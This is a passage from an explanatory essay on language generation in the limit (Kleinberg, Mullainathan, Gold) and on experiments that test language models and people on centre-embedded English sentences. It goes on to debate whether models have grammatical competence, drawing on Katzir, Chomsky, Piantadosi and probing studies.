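For a finite list of languages, there is a fixed number of examples, depending only on the list, after which a learner can produce valid new strings forever. For the list above, that number is zero, since the multiples of 24 belong to all four languages. No such number exists for identifying the language. An adversary that has picked the multiples of 2 can hold back 2, 6, 10 and so on for as long as it likes, and until one of them appears, the learner cannot distinguish the multiples of 2 from the multiples of 4.

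The algorithm also works when the adversary supplies the opening of a string at each step, much as a user prompts a language model, and the learner has to complete it. The learner can still succeed on every list of languages, provided that each opening has arbitrarily long continuations in every language on the list.

### How much of the language the learner covers

A learner that plays safe may produce very little of the language. Suppose the list also contains languages with exceptions, such as the multiples of 8 together with 4 and 12, or the multiples of 16 together with any finite set of other multiples of 4. However many multiples of 4 the adversary reveals, some language on the list contains all of them but is otherwise as sparse as the multiples of 16, and others are sparser still. The learner may keep switching to sparser languages forever, even though everything it produces will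 be valid.

A speaker could do the same with the grammar for Ann and Bob by never mentioning Bob. "Ann sleeps", "Ann thinks that Ann sleeps" and so on are all grammatical, and there is always a longer one. But the speaker would use only 11 of the 4,094 sentences up to depth 10, and the share shrinks as the depth grows.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the learner's early errors to hallucination, in which a language model makes things up, and its later narrowness to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output. They ask whether a learner must give up breadth to be sure of producing valid strings.

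The answer depends on how one measures breadth. In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) describe their earlier proof that some learner can win on any list and also cover half of the language. They put the strings in order, for instance by importance, and measure what share of the first n the learner ever produces as n grows. No learner can guarantee more than half, because even one that knew the language would lose about half of the strings to an adversary who revealed one for each string the learner produced. With three outputs per turn, the learner could cover three quarters.

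An average can hide gaps, however. Suppose we delete the numbers from 1,024 to 1,034, from 2,048 to 2,059, and so on, making each gap one number longer than the last. The gaps grow without limit, yet the share of missing numbers falls towards zero. Similarly, a model might cover half of English overall but hardly any sentences on some topic. Kleinberg and Wei therefore also measured coverage in every sufficiently long stretch of the language. By this measure, the positive result no longer holds for some lists, where every winning learner must leave arbitrarily long stretches almost empty.

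In a follow-up, *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) calculated the best local coverage a learner can guarantee. If the strings lie along a line, the best share can be anything from zero to a half, depending on the language and the others on the list, and a single learner can achieve the best share for every language. If the strings lie on a grid with two or more dimensions, which is closer to how language models represent text, there may be no best learner, because covering one possible language as well as possible can mean covering another one worse.

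### Learners that forget

The algorithm needs every example it has seen, and neither people nor language models keep such a record. Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues (2026), in *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory*, studied a learner with no memory, which reacts only to the string in front of it. At each step it names an infinite set of strings rather than a single one, and it wins if from some point on all of these sets lie inside the language. This learner can win on every list in which the adversary repeats each string only finitely often. Without that condition, an adversary who found a string that provoked a mistake could keep showing it.

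A learner that forgets examples can guarantee less breadth. On infinite lists, a learner with limited memory cannot in general guarantee covering any fixed share of the language. On a list of ten languages, a learner without memory can guarantee only that the sets it names will cover at least 1/126 of the language infinitely often. Competition for strings does not cap coverage at a half here, because the whole set counts. Remembering the most recent examples doesn't improve the worst case, no matter how many the learner keeps, because the adversary can separate informative examples with long runs of useless ones. If the learner can choose which examples to keep, three raise the guarantee to 1/20, and eight let it cover the whole language.

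Limited memory hinders identification more than generation. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a list of three languages from which a learner that remembers only its last guess cannot always identify the right one. On any finite list, though, such a learner can settle on a language that differs from the right one in only finitely many strings.

### What follows for the criterion

An endless stream of new, grammatical sentences is therefore weak evidence that the speaker or program producing them has identified the language. At step 4 in the table, the learner would have produced valid numbers while working from the multiples of 8. Nobody would notice its mistake without asking whether 12 belonged to the language. Experimenters therefore need to test how a system treats sentences it would not have produced itself, including ungrammatical ones.

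At every step, this learner has a finite description of an infinite language, and so has the kind of rules that Chomsky requires. But they may be the rules of a different language, and the learner may keep replacing them forever. Similarly, two people could talk for years without noticing that their grammars differ. But people also understand sentences they would never say, which the game does not require of the learner.

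Winning even Gold's harder game would not be enough to meet the criterion. Both games treat a language as only a set of strings, so identifying it amounts to weak generation. A learner could identify exactly the right strings for English and still group "pancakes or bacon and eggs" in only one way.

The theorem also has no bearing on whether English is infinite. Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume that every language on the list is infinite, which excludes the capped languages that a sceptic like Pullum regards as possible.

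### What the game leaves out

The learner has unlimited time, and the theorem puts no general limit on how many mistakes it makes before it produces only valid new strings. It also gets no help from probabilities, because the adversary may reveal strings in the most misleading order it can find. Children and language models, by contrast, hear or read common sentences far more often than rare ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue that such regularities cannot be the basic reason why producing language is possible, since a learner can manage without them, but they don't object to developers using them.

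The game does not test meaning. A learner that answered every question with another multiple of 4 would win, but nobody could hold a conversation with it. The game also leaves out Descartes's requirement that speech be appropriate to the situation.

The adversary also gives no feedback and never shows the learner a string that is wrong. According to the abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, Gold found that a learner that sees every possible string marked as right or wrong can identify any context-sensitive language, a class that includes nearly all the languages discussed so far. If the candidates were the infinite language of Ann and Bob and its capped versions, the learner could start by naming the infinite one. If the teacher then marked a sentence as wrong because it was too deep, the learner would switch to the cap just below the shallowest such sentence. Many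 researchers think that children get little or no correction of this kind, and the text that language models learn from rarely marks which sentences are ungrammatical.

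## Tests of language models on nested English

The theorems do not show what trained language models do with English, but experimenters can find out by testing them on nested sentences. Models' scores on such sentences rose steeply between 2020 and 2025. A model can pass many of the tests without analysing the whole sentence, though, so the details of each test matter as much as the scores.

### Choosing the verb

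In the oldest method, experimenters give a model the beginning of a sentence and compare the probabilities it assigns to two forms of the next verb. After "The keys that the man holds", a model that has linked the verb to "keys" will give "are" a higher probability than "is".

In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), the neuroscientist Yair Lakretz and colleagues used this method on networks of an older kind, trained on Italian, which read one word at a time. In each network, a handful of the 1,300 units stored whether a subject was singular or plural until the network reached a distant verb. When the researchers switched off two of these units, the average score on sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun before the verb fell to chance. A mechanism this small should be able to track only one distant subject at a time,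 but "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters" has two. As the researchers predicted, the network usually got the outer verb right but made many errors on the inner one.

They then showed 61 psychology students in Milan similar sentences, one word at a time, and asked them to spot errors. The students also did worse on the inner verb than on the outer one, although the outer verb is further from its subject. But when the two subjects differed in number, the students had about the same extra trouble with the inner verb whether or not a phrase like "near the fathers" came before it, while the network had much more trouble when such a phrase was there.

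Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, repeated the test on eight transformers, including four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). After "The keys that the man", the GPT-2 models nearly always favoured "holds" over "hold". After "The keys that the man near the cabinets", they favoured the incorrect "hold" more often than not. The singular "man" stands between two plurals here, and the models made the verb agree with the plurals. GPT-2 scored below chance only on this combination of singular and plural nouns. It scored above chance on the main verb, even though that verb is further from its subject.

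Andrew Lampinen, a cognitive scientist, objected that the comparison favoured people. The students in Milan had read instructions, practised on 40 sentences at the start of each session and learned after every answer whether they were right. The models received only the beginning of a sentence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports Lampinen's further finding that even trained people seem to perform near chance the first few times they meet the difficult structures.

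Lampinen therefore put two or eight example sentences in the prompt of Chinchilla, a transformer, before each test. According to *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026), a review of research comparing people with language models, with two examples a version with 7 billion weights did at least as well as people, and a version with 70 billion did better than people on almost every nested structure. Both versions improved further with eight examples.

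Examples in a prompt don't change a language model's weights, so the model must already have had the ability to use them. But the examples may have led it to apply a rule it had already learned, or they may have given it a pattern to copy. The same doubt arises about the sample sentences that Craun and Freedle gave their subjects in 1969.

### Asking who did what

Verb agreement has only two possible answers, and a model can choose the right one without identifying the subject when all the nouns are singular or all are plural. Questions about meaning are more demanding. Hardt (2025), in *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs*, gave four models sentences with one to four layers of centre-embedding, such as "The teacher the student the driver saw hit is happy". The question "Who saw who?" concerns the innermost verb, and the answer is "the driver saw the student". "Who hit who?" concerns the next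 verb out, and the answer is "the student hit the teacher".

Of the four models, OpenAI's GPT-4 did best. The table shows the percentage of its answers that were correct on 200 sentences at each depth.

| Question | Examples in the prompt | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innermost verb | 0 | 50 | 38.5 | 19.5 |
| Innermost verb | 5 | 100 | 90 | 84.5 |
| Next verb out | 0 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
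| Next verb out | 5 | 90.5 | 98 | 41 |
| Next verb out | 25 | 99.5 | 100 | 84 |
| Next verb out, noun phrases of varying length | 15 | 95 | 100 | 63.5 |

Without examples, GPT-4 did poorly beyond one layer of nesting. Hardt looked at ten of its wrong answers about the innermost verb in sentences with two layers, and all ten gave the right subject but the wrong object. These sentences contain only three nouns, so GPT-4 must have taken the first noun as the object, with answers like "the driver saw the teacher". Blumenthal's subjects read such sentences in a similar way, as two people both acting on a third.

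Hardt asked about the second verb because a question about the first, innermost verb is too easy to answer by position. The subject and object of that verb are always the two noun phrases just before it. Hardt then mixed noun phrases of two and three words, such as "the driver" and "the young student", so that a model couldn't find the answer by counting back a fixed number of words.

These controls leave one shortcut open, because the examples in the prompt always had the same depth as the test sentence. In every three-layer sentence, the answer to the second question consists of the third noun, the verb and the second noun, in that order. A model could learn that template from a few examples without matching any other nouns to verbs. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to give examples with one or two layers and test on four, as McCoy and colleagues did with people who learned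 their artificial language.

The largest comparison of people and models, *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025), has a similar weakness. It tested 31 models and a large group of English speakers on seven kinds of difficult sentence. People averaged 28.3 per cent. OpenAI's o3 reached 74.5 per cent, and its GPT-5 reached 88.9 per cent when it wrote a long chain of thought first ("thinking").

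These averages, given as percentages, mix nesting with other difficulties. Four of the seven kinds of sentence are garden-path sentences, which lead readers into a wrong analysis they must then abandon. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most people wrongly conclude that the man hunted the deer. Only one kind has two layers of centre-embedding, as in "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", and there the models did far better than people.

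| | Two layers of centre-embedding | Average of all seven kinds |
|---|---|---|
| People | 32.3 | 28.3 |
| o3 | 98 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5, little thinking | 98 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 68.7 |
| Llama, 90 billion weights | 88 | 49.4 |
| Llama, 11 billion weights | 62 | 59.6 |

However, the question always concerned the deepest clause. For the sentence about the man, it was "Who did the student like?" A model can answer this from "the teacher that the student liked", which has only one layer of embedding, while ignoring "the man", "called" and "sat". The 98 per cent score is therefore weak evidence of how o3 and GPT-5 handle the second layer. Hardt's results suggest how much the choice of question matters, since GPT-4's score without examples fell from 50 to 16.5 per cent when the question moved one verb outwards.

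### When meaning misleads

Knowledge of the world is another shortcut. In a test from *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020), a model passes if it assigns a higher probability to "The painting that the artist painted deteriorated" than to "The painting that the artist deteriorated painted". Anyone who knows that artists paint and paintings deteriorate has a good chance of choosing correctly without understanding relative clauses.

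In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) built a test to separate the two kinds of knowledge. They wrote 180 plausible sentences with one to six layers of centre-embedding, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed", and matched them with 180 implausible sentences of the same form, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". To make these, they listed typical actions for each animal, vehicle or profession and gave each noun the actions of the next noun in the sentence. They asked six questions about every noun, 9,720 in all.

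Without chain of thought, the three models tested (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) answered about 80 per cent of questions correctly at one layer of nesting and between 24 and 52 per cent at six. The plausibility of the sentence made little difference at one and two layers. From three layers on, the models did better on plausible sentences, and the gap grew to more than nine percentage points at six layers. The difference between plausible and implausible sentences was largest for questions like "What did the waiter do?", on which the models averaged 78.8 per cent and 51.2 per cent respectively.

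Madhusudan and colleagues go too far in concluding that models abandon structural analysis for associations of meaning as sentences get deeper. First, swapping the verbs removes a helpful clue and also gives each verb a more natural subject elsewhere in the sentence, so meaning suggests a wrong answer. A system that analysed the structure imperfectly and gave some weight to meaning would show the same gap between plausible and implausible sentences. Second, Claude still answered 43 per cent of the simplest questions correctly on implausible sentences with six layers. Such a sentence has seven nouns and seven verbs, so guessing would succeed only about 15 per cent of the time. Relying on meaning would usually give a wrong answer, so Claude must have been using some of the structure.

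The most difficult questions in the test are hard to interpret. One is "What is the consequence of the dog's involvement?", to which the expected answer is sometimes "none". Claude scored about 50 per cent or less on these questions even with a single layer of embedding, so they probably test something other than the ability to handle nesting, such as whether a model can guess what kind of answer is expected.

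### Chain of thought as pencil and paper

Experimenters can turn chain of thought on or off in some language models while keeping the weights fixed, so they can test Miller and Chomsky's memory-aid prediction without any teaching. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that there is no reason to expect more time or working memory to change how current models handle centre-embedding.

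Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the cleanest test in the study by Madhusudan and colleagues because the same model can answer with or without thinking. DeepSeek's thinking model, R1, had extra training that DeepSeek-V3 lacked, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of memory from that of training. The table gives Claude's percentage of correct answers to the simplest questions, about what each person or thing in the sentence did and who acted on it.

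| Layers | Plausible, no thinking | Plausible, thinking | Implausible, no thinking | Implausible, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 100 | 95.4 | 99.2 |
| 2 | 88.4 | 99.5 | 81.8 | 93.4 |
| 3 | 84.1 | 97.9 | 66.9 | 93.4 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 97.4 | 53.0 | 93.4 |
| 5 | 83.9 | 99.5 | 51.0 | 93.1 |
| 6 | 80.9 | 94.6 | 43.0 | 91.9 |

On implausible sentences, thinking added about four points at one layer of nesting and about 49 points at six. It also removed most of the difference between plausible and implausible sentences. Miller and Chomsky's device M should behave this way, and the results contradict the claim that more working memory would make no difference.

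Thinking did not help everywhere. On medium-difficulty questions about implausible sentences with one layer, it lowered Claude's score from 95.0 to 82.5 per cent. This may be partly because one question asks how many "distinct entities" a sentence contains, which is vague enough to confuse a careful person too. In one instance, Claude and DeepSeek both reached the expected answer, four, and then considered whether "the case" should count.

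In the study by Amouyal and colleagues, thinking helped some models but not others. On sentences with two layers, it raised the score of a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights from 25 to 86 per cent, and that of a Qwen model with 8 billion from 66 to 86. It lowered the score of the smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion weights, from 52 to 25. o3 and GPT-5 scored 98 per cent at both low and high effort. OpenAI doesn't let users turn thinking off completely, so even the low-effort scores may depend on some chain of thought.

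GPT-5 gained mainly on the garden-path sentences, by up to 55 points on the kind with the man and the deer. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that nested sentences strain working memory, which models have more of than people, whereas garden-path sentences require the reader to discard a wrong interpretation. They have not yet tested this explanation.

Lappin cites a related argument by Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen, who attribute the models' advantage over people to their access to earlier text. A transformer can consult every word in its context window exactly, however far back it is, so even a model that answers at once has the sentence in front of it, like a person reading from a page. Chain of thought also lets the model write down intermediate results. On implausible sentences with six layers, Claude got fewer than half of the simplest questions right with the sentence alone, and more than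 nine in ten when it could also write notes. In the study by Vasishth and colleagues, readers who could study whole sentences but couldn't take notes did little better than guessing.

Chain-of-thought reasoning does not prevent every error. On one implausible sentence, Gemini reasoned that a bicycle "cycled around" something because that made sense, although the structure of the sentence required "orbited". On another, Gemini answered that nobody reads the mailman his rights, although the sentence says the teacher does. DeepSeek got the second one right after 3,498 tokens of circular reasoning, and Claude after 601 tokens of methodical analysis.

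Experimenters would have to change the notes to find out whether their content matters or only the additional computation. In *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, Boman (2026) proposes four versions of each trial, in which the model reads its own notes, a correct set, a set with one small error, or irrelevant text of the same length. If the model relies on its notes to track who did what, an error about one noun and its verb should make the answer about that pair wrong without affecting the others. Boman reports that experiments are under way but gives no results.

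### Missing verbs and invented words

An experimenter can ask whether a sentence is grammatical instead of what it means. English speakers fall for the missing-verb illusion, and early language models did no better. Hardt cites a 2023 study in which models of the GPT-3 family judged centre-embedded sentences no better than chance, and a 2024 study in which models did almost perfectly on most grammatical constructions but not on centre-embedding, where people were also near chance.

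In *Evaluating the Linguistic Competence of Large Language Models*, Wang measured the improbability that GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 2 assigned to grammatical and ungrammatical centre-embedded sentences. Both models distinguished the two types to some degree, but not as clearly as native speakers do.

Hardt gave GPT-4 an equal mix of complete sentences and sentences with a verb missing, such as "The teacher the student the driver saw is happy". Given either no examples or five, its judgements were at or below chance, which is 50 per cent. Given ten, it was right 83.5 per cent of the time at two layers of nesting, 66.5 at three and 59 at four. GPT-4 did much worse at noticing a missing verb than at answering questions about complete sentences.

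Chain of thought does not always prevent the illusion. Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, asked o3-mini, a small OpenAI model set to its highest thinking effort, whether "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John" is grammatical. The model failed to detect that "the nurse" has no verb, and when asked to diagram the sentence's structure, it added a second "met". Because the model had room for notes, its failure counts against the idea that it was merely short of memory. But the evidence is limited to one sentence and one small model, and English speakers make the same mistake.

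Murphy and colleagues also used an invented word so that meaning could not help the model. "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" is grammatical and means that dogs that other dogs follow themselves follow dogs. The researchers told the model to treat "glart" as both a noun for a group of alien creatures and a verb meaning "to please". The model accepted "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts", which has one word too many. It also accepted a string with three extra words.

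This is a stricter control than implausible content, because an invented word has no typical subjects or objects. But repeating a single word also removes everything that normally helps a reader tell nouns from verbs. A fairer version would use several invented words with ordinary endings and ask who did what to whom, as in "The blick that the dax that the wug morped fepped slept". The experimenter could then compare the answers with those for real words at the same depth of nesting.

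### Have people and models taken the same test?

Lampinen objected that experimenters had helped people more than models. In the comparison by Amouyal and colleagues, the models had the advantage. After two practice items, each person saw one sentence, one word at a time, for half a second per word. They then had five seconds to answer, and the experimenters counted late answers as wrong. The models had the entire sentence available while answering, along with four worked examples of other kinds of sentence. People scored 32.3 per cent and GPT-5 scored 98 per cent, a gap that partly reflects the difference in how the sentences were presented.

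Showing each person a single sentence prevents them from getting tired or learning the pattern. The design also yields about 400 human answers on sentences with two layers, enough for a reliable average. But it measures how people handle their first such sentence under time pressure, so it doesn't measure what they could work out given more time.

Madhusudan and colleagues also ran a small pilot study with people, who scored 83 per cent on plausible sentences with one layer of nesting, 67 with two, 39 with three and 72 with four. On implausible sentences, they did equally well at one layer, worse at two and four, and better at three. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that people may switch strategies when meaning conflicts with structure.

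The sample is too small to support this. There were 24 volunteers, and each saw one sentence. At each depth, three people answered six questions about a single plausible sentence, which makes 18 answers. The four percentages correspond to 15, 12, 7 and 13 correct answers. Scores may have recovered at four layers only because that sentence was easier than the one with three, or because one of its three readers was unusually good.

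Hardt's informal survey asked nine people about sentences like those given to the models, four each with one, two and three layers of nesting. They were right 89 per cent of the time at one layer, 61 per cent at two and 53 per cent at three. At two and three layers, GPT-4 did worse than they did when it was given no examples, and much better when it was given five. Whether the model or people do better therefore depends on how much help the experimenter gives each.

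A balanced comparison would give people and models the same sentences and examples, and test both with and without notes. The models' answers improve a lot when they can write, but none of these studies tested people who had paper, time and a reason to try hard.

### Depths that ordinary text does not contain

Programmers who train small networks can withhold deeply nested sentences from the training data and test on them later. Nobody can do this with a commercial model that has already been trained, but deep nesting is rare in ordinary writing. Karlsson found nothing deeper than three layers, so sentences with four to six are probably new to any model, apart from the examples that linguists and psychologists invent.

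If Claude had only learned the patterns of ordinary text, its accuracy should drop sharply after two or three layers. Without thinking, its scores on implausible sentences fell with each added layer, most steeply before the fourth, but with thinking they hardly changed between two layers and six. This is the best evidence in these studies that a model can apply a general procedure to nested sentences, because the test combines unfamiliar depths with misleading content.

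The procedure may still be narrower than a rule of English grammar. Every sentence in this test puts all its nouns before all its verbs, so a model can solve it by matching the two lists in reverse order, as Larkin and Burns taught people to do with digits. This method fails on "The dog that chased the cat that the boy saw barked", where it would have the boy chasing something and the cat seeing something. Mixing such sentences with the usual kind, at the same depths, would distinguish a system that groups words into clauses from one that only matches lists.

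Boman proposes further controls for tests of subject-verb agreement. A model would read "The report that the senators that the journalist interviewed criticised" and choose between "was" and "were". The experimenter would use the same words in every combination of singular and plural, so that the test favours neither answer, and would save some depths of nesting for the final test.

*HypotaxBench* (2026), a newer test, asks each of 27 models to write the most deeply nested grammatical sentence it can, then to beat its previous attempt. Software measures the depth, another model checks that the sentence makes sense, and the site compares the results with sentences by Henry James and Virginia Woolf. The depth measure includes right-branching, so a model can score well with a long chain of "who thought that", which needs no stack. A version that counted only centre-embedding would come closer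 to Chomsky's question, particularly if the model then had to answer questions about its own sentence.

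## Do language models have a competence behind their performance?

When people misunderstand "the rat the cat the dog bit chased died", linguists in Chomsky's tradition attribute the mistake to limited memory and hold that people still know the rules. Language models misunderstand such sentences too, and some do much better when they can write notes first. Linguists disagree about whether the same explanation applies to the models.

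### The case against

The linguist Roni Katzir thinks that language models have no competence behind their performance. *Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition* (Katzir 2023) points out that people's trouble with centre-embedding varies with noise, sleep and available time, and that they often succeed on a second attempt. We should expect this from someone who knows the rules but struggles to apply them. Katzir argues that a model's behaviour, by contrast, directly reflects what it has learned. In 2023 GPT-4 generally analysed centre-embedded sentences correctly and the older GPT-3.5 often did not, but on this view a lack of memory did not keep either model from applying what it knew.

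Katzir makes the same argument about errors like "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", where the verb agrees with the nearby singular "cabinet" instead of its plural subject. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports that models struggle with agreement in complex structures that are also difficult for people. Katzir considers the resemblance superficial because people who reread their sentence will often correct it, whereas the model's error is part of what it has learned.

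Imry Ziv, Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Katzir develop the case in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*. They note that nested sentences get harder for people with each layer, slow them down, and can be easier when the innermost noun is a pronoun, as in "the rat the cat I chased bit died". A string like "John ate apple the", however, is simply bad. They attribute the difficulty of nesting to memory and the badness of the scrambled string to grammar. They see no such division between memory and grammar in models, so they see no reason to expect extra time or memory to help.

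They also argue that language models supply only likelihoods and have no separate notion of correctness. People recognise that a doubly nested sentence can be correct but unlikely, and that the sentence about the keys is incorrect but likely. When Katzir asked ChatGPT to continue a sentence, it chose the common but ungrammatical "are" over the grammatical but less expected "destroys".

Part of their case concerns only whether models are good theories of human language. Ziv and colleagues estimate that a child would need more than 800,000 years to hear as much language as Meta used to train one of its smaller Llama models. This is a good reason to doubt that children learn as Llama did, but it doesn't show whether the trained model has a grammar of English.

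### Chomsky on language models

Chomsky has been more dismissive. Piantadosi collects several of his remarks in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, the paper that provoked Katzir's reply. Chomsky told the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that GPT-3 had achieved nothing except using up a lot of California's energy. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that deep learning is useful, like a bulldozer, but reveals nothing about human language. In a 2023 newspaper article, he and two co-authors wrote that such models have "ineradicable defects". Piantadosi replies that models of the time already handled some of the article's examples, such as "John is too stubborn to talk to".

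These remarks rest on the argument that language models explain nothing because they can learn anything. Chomsky compares them to a theory of physics that says only "Anything goes", which is compatible with every law of nature and every impossible one. But this objection applies to the untrained network. As Piantadosi notes, a trained model carries out one particular computation, and only the trained model is a candidate for knowing English.

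Even the untrained network is less permissive than the joke suggests. Richard Futrell, who led the study of Pirahã stories, and the linguist Kyle Mahowald took part in a 2024 study that trained models on English and on distorted versions of English unlike any human language. Their paper *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) reports that every distorted version was harder to learn than English. It also cites a 2003 experiment in which people learned an "impossible" variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. So the ability to learn such languages would not set machines apart from people.

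### Does more memory leave models unchanged?

Katzir's claim about memory is the easiest to check, and Claude's large gains from writing notes show that it is false as a general claim. Katzir made it in April 2023, when chatbots seldom wrote long notes before answering. But Ziv and colleagues kept it in a January 2026 revision, three months after Madhusudan and colleagues published Claude's results.

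The contrast with people is also less well supported than Katzir assumes, because the readers tested by Vasishth and colleagues gained little from having the whole sentence in view. Extra workspace has a larger and better-measured effect on some models than on people.

Claude is not M\*, the model that covers only the sentences it can already manage, because M\* cannot use extra memory without a redesign, and nobody redesigned Claude before letting it write notes. But Claude may not be M either, the model that has the rules but runs out of workspace. It can solve many puzzles that have nothing to do with English, and it may have treated nested sentences as one more puzzle. In the same way, Bob, who had memorised the answers to easy multiplications, might be clever enough to work out 4,738 × 9,216 with pencil and paper from products he remembers, although he never learned long multiplication.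 Christiansen raised the same doubt about people.

In the tests by Amouyal and colleagues, thinking helped only models above a certain size, so a model evidently needs some existing ability to benefit from workspace. That ability could be knowledge of relative clauses or a general skill at working through problems step by step.

An experimenter could try to tell a clever Bob from a model with its own rules of English by comparing nested English sentences with equally deep strings from an invented language whose rule the prompt explains. A clever Bob should do about equally well on both, while a model with its own rules should do better on the English, especially when it has to answer at once. Larkin and Burns's students did no better with real sentences than with bare lists, so by a similar test they look like clever Bobs.

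Notes give a model extra words as well as workspace, but some networks can take extra time without writing anything. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculation more times before it answers. In one test, the model had to fill in what was too big when somebody putting glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks". The test sentence isn't nested, but it shows that a model can fail for lack of time.

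### Likely sentences and correct ones

Katzir is right that likelihood and correctness are different, but a string's probability can still depend on whether it is correct. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, assume that speakers start with a message, put it into words, and occasionally make a mistake. The probability of a string then depends on how likely the message is and how many errors the string contains.

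Suppose that one remark in a thousand expresses message A, one in a million expresses message B, and speakers make a particular slip one time in a hundred. The faulty wording of A then turns up once in 100,000 remarks, about ten times as often as the correct wording of B, so no probability cut-off can separate all the correct sentences from all the faulty ones. But the correct wording of A is about a hundred times as likely as the faulty one, so comparing two wordings of the same message does show which one is grammatical.

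GPT-2 shows the same effect. It assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually write about a single moon. Hu and colleagues tested their account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly overall, as they had predicted, but within closely matched pairs, differences in probability correlated with differences in people's judgements.

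The sentence about the keys is therefore a weaker example than it seems. "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" expresses the same message without the slip, and it will be the more likely of the two as long as most writers get the verb right. The example shows only that a slip can be more likely than some unrelated correct sentence.

The account assumes that errors are rare, but this may not be true of nested sentences. English speakers often prefer a doubly nested sentence with one of its verbs missing. If writers leave the verb out more often than they include it, a perfect predictor of text will give the ungrammatical version a higher probability. That would not be evidence that the predictor lacks the rule, since a person who has the rule might write the same thing.

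Portelance and Jasbi have another answer to Katzir. They distinguish the likelihood of a string from the likelihood that a model's learned structures derive it, and treat the second as grammaticality. They admit that researchers don't always have a clear way to extract this second likelihood from a model, so their proposal is more a research programme than a result.

### Looking for correctness inside a model

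Ziv and colleagues allow that research on the inner workings of models might eventually uncover a notion of correctness. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked for such a notion in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion weights, all trained only to predict text.

Li and Kim took the list of numbers that a transformer computes for the punctuation mark at the end of each sentence, by which point it has processed all the words. They averaged the lists for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately, then subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of possible lists, and they classified a new sentence by which side of the midpoint between the two averages it fell on along that direction. This kind of classifier, called a probe, is so simple that it can do little except pick up a distinction that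 the model already makes.

They built one set of probes from example sentences in linguistics papers and a textbook, and tested them on 67 other sets of sentences, each about one point of grammar. The probes beat chance on 13 per cent of the sets in the smallest model and on 94 per cent in the best one. When applied partway through a sentence, the probes detected an error at the word where it occurred, but nothing at the word before it.

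To test whether the probes were just measuring probability, Li and Kim built new ones from the least probable fifth of the grammatical sentences and the most probable fifth of the ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability would have learned to treat improbable sentences as grammatical, and would have failed on ordinary sentences. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model. Using nonsensical but grammatical sentences also had little effect on the probes' accuracy.

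This is strong evidence against Katzir's statement that the distinction between likely and grammatical is "entirely foreign" to language models. But Li and Kim go too far when they describe the question as settled. In the five models with the clearest signal, successful probes were right about two-thirds of the time on English sentences, where guessing would be right half the time. A probe also shows only that the information is present, and Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can sometimes decode a feature from a network that makes no significant use of it. Li and Kim have also not yet connected their direction to the structure that a grammar assigns to sentences.

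### Learning from strings

Futrell and Mahowald think that many objections to language models rest on an argument they call the String Statistics Strawman:

1. Language is a system of rules that gives sentences their structure.
2. Language models, like the old tables of word sequences, are statistical models that learn from strings of words.
3. Chomsky showed in 1957 that statistics about strings are not enough to characterise such a system.
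4. Therefore language models do not model language in this sense.

The argument depends on confusing the data a learner learns from with what it learns. People learn language from sound, and nobody concludes that they can represent only patterns of sound. Probabilities are also compatible with structure. If we attach a probability to each of the four rules for Ann and Bob, the grammar will give every sentence a probability as well as a structure. This reply is correct, but it shows only that language models could have a grammar.

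Piantadosi argues that language models do have a competence behind their performance. He cites research in which models' internal states came to resemble the tree diagrams that linguists draw, and a study in which more tree-like models generalised better. Futrell and Mahowald cite work on forming questions. English speakers turn "The boy who is singing can dance" into "Can the boy who is singing dance?" by moving the verb of the main clause. Moving the first verb would give the ungrammatical "Is the boy who singing can dance?" In a 2018 study, networks trained to turn statements into questions learned the rule based on word order, but in a 2025 study, models trained on the same data with a more realistic goal learned the rule based on structure.

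Researchers have also changed part of a network's internal state to see how its output changes. This gives better evidence than a probe because it shows what the network uses to produce its output. Futrell and Mahowald admit that a flexible enough method can find structure that is not there, and that models sometimes analyse sentences wrongly. But they reject the demand for a circuit that carries out a grammatical rule exactly, since a brain would probably fail that test too. Their point is fair, but to meet Chomsky's criterion, the tree structures found for ordinary sentences would also have to appear in sentences with four or five layers of nesting.

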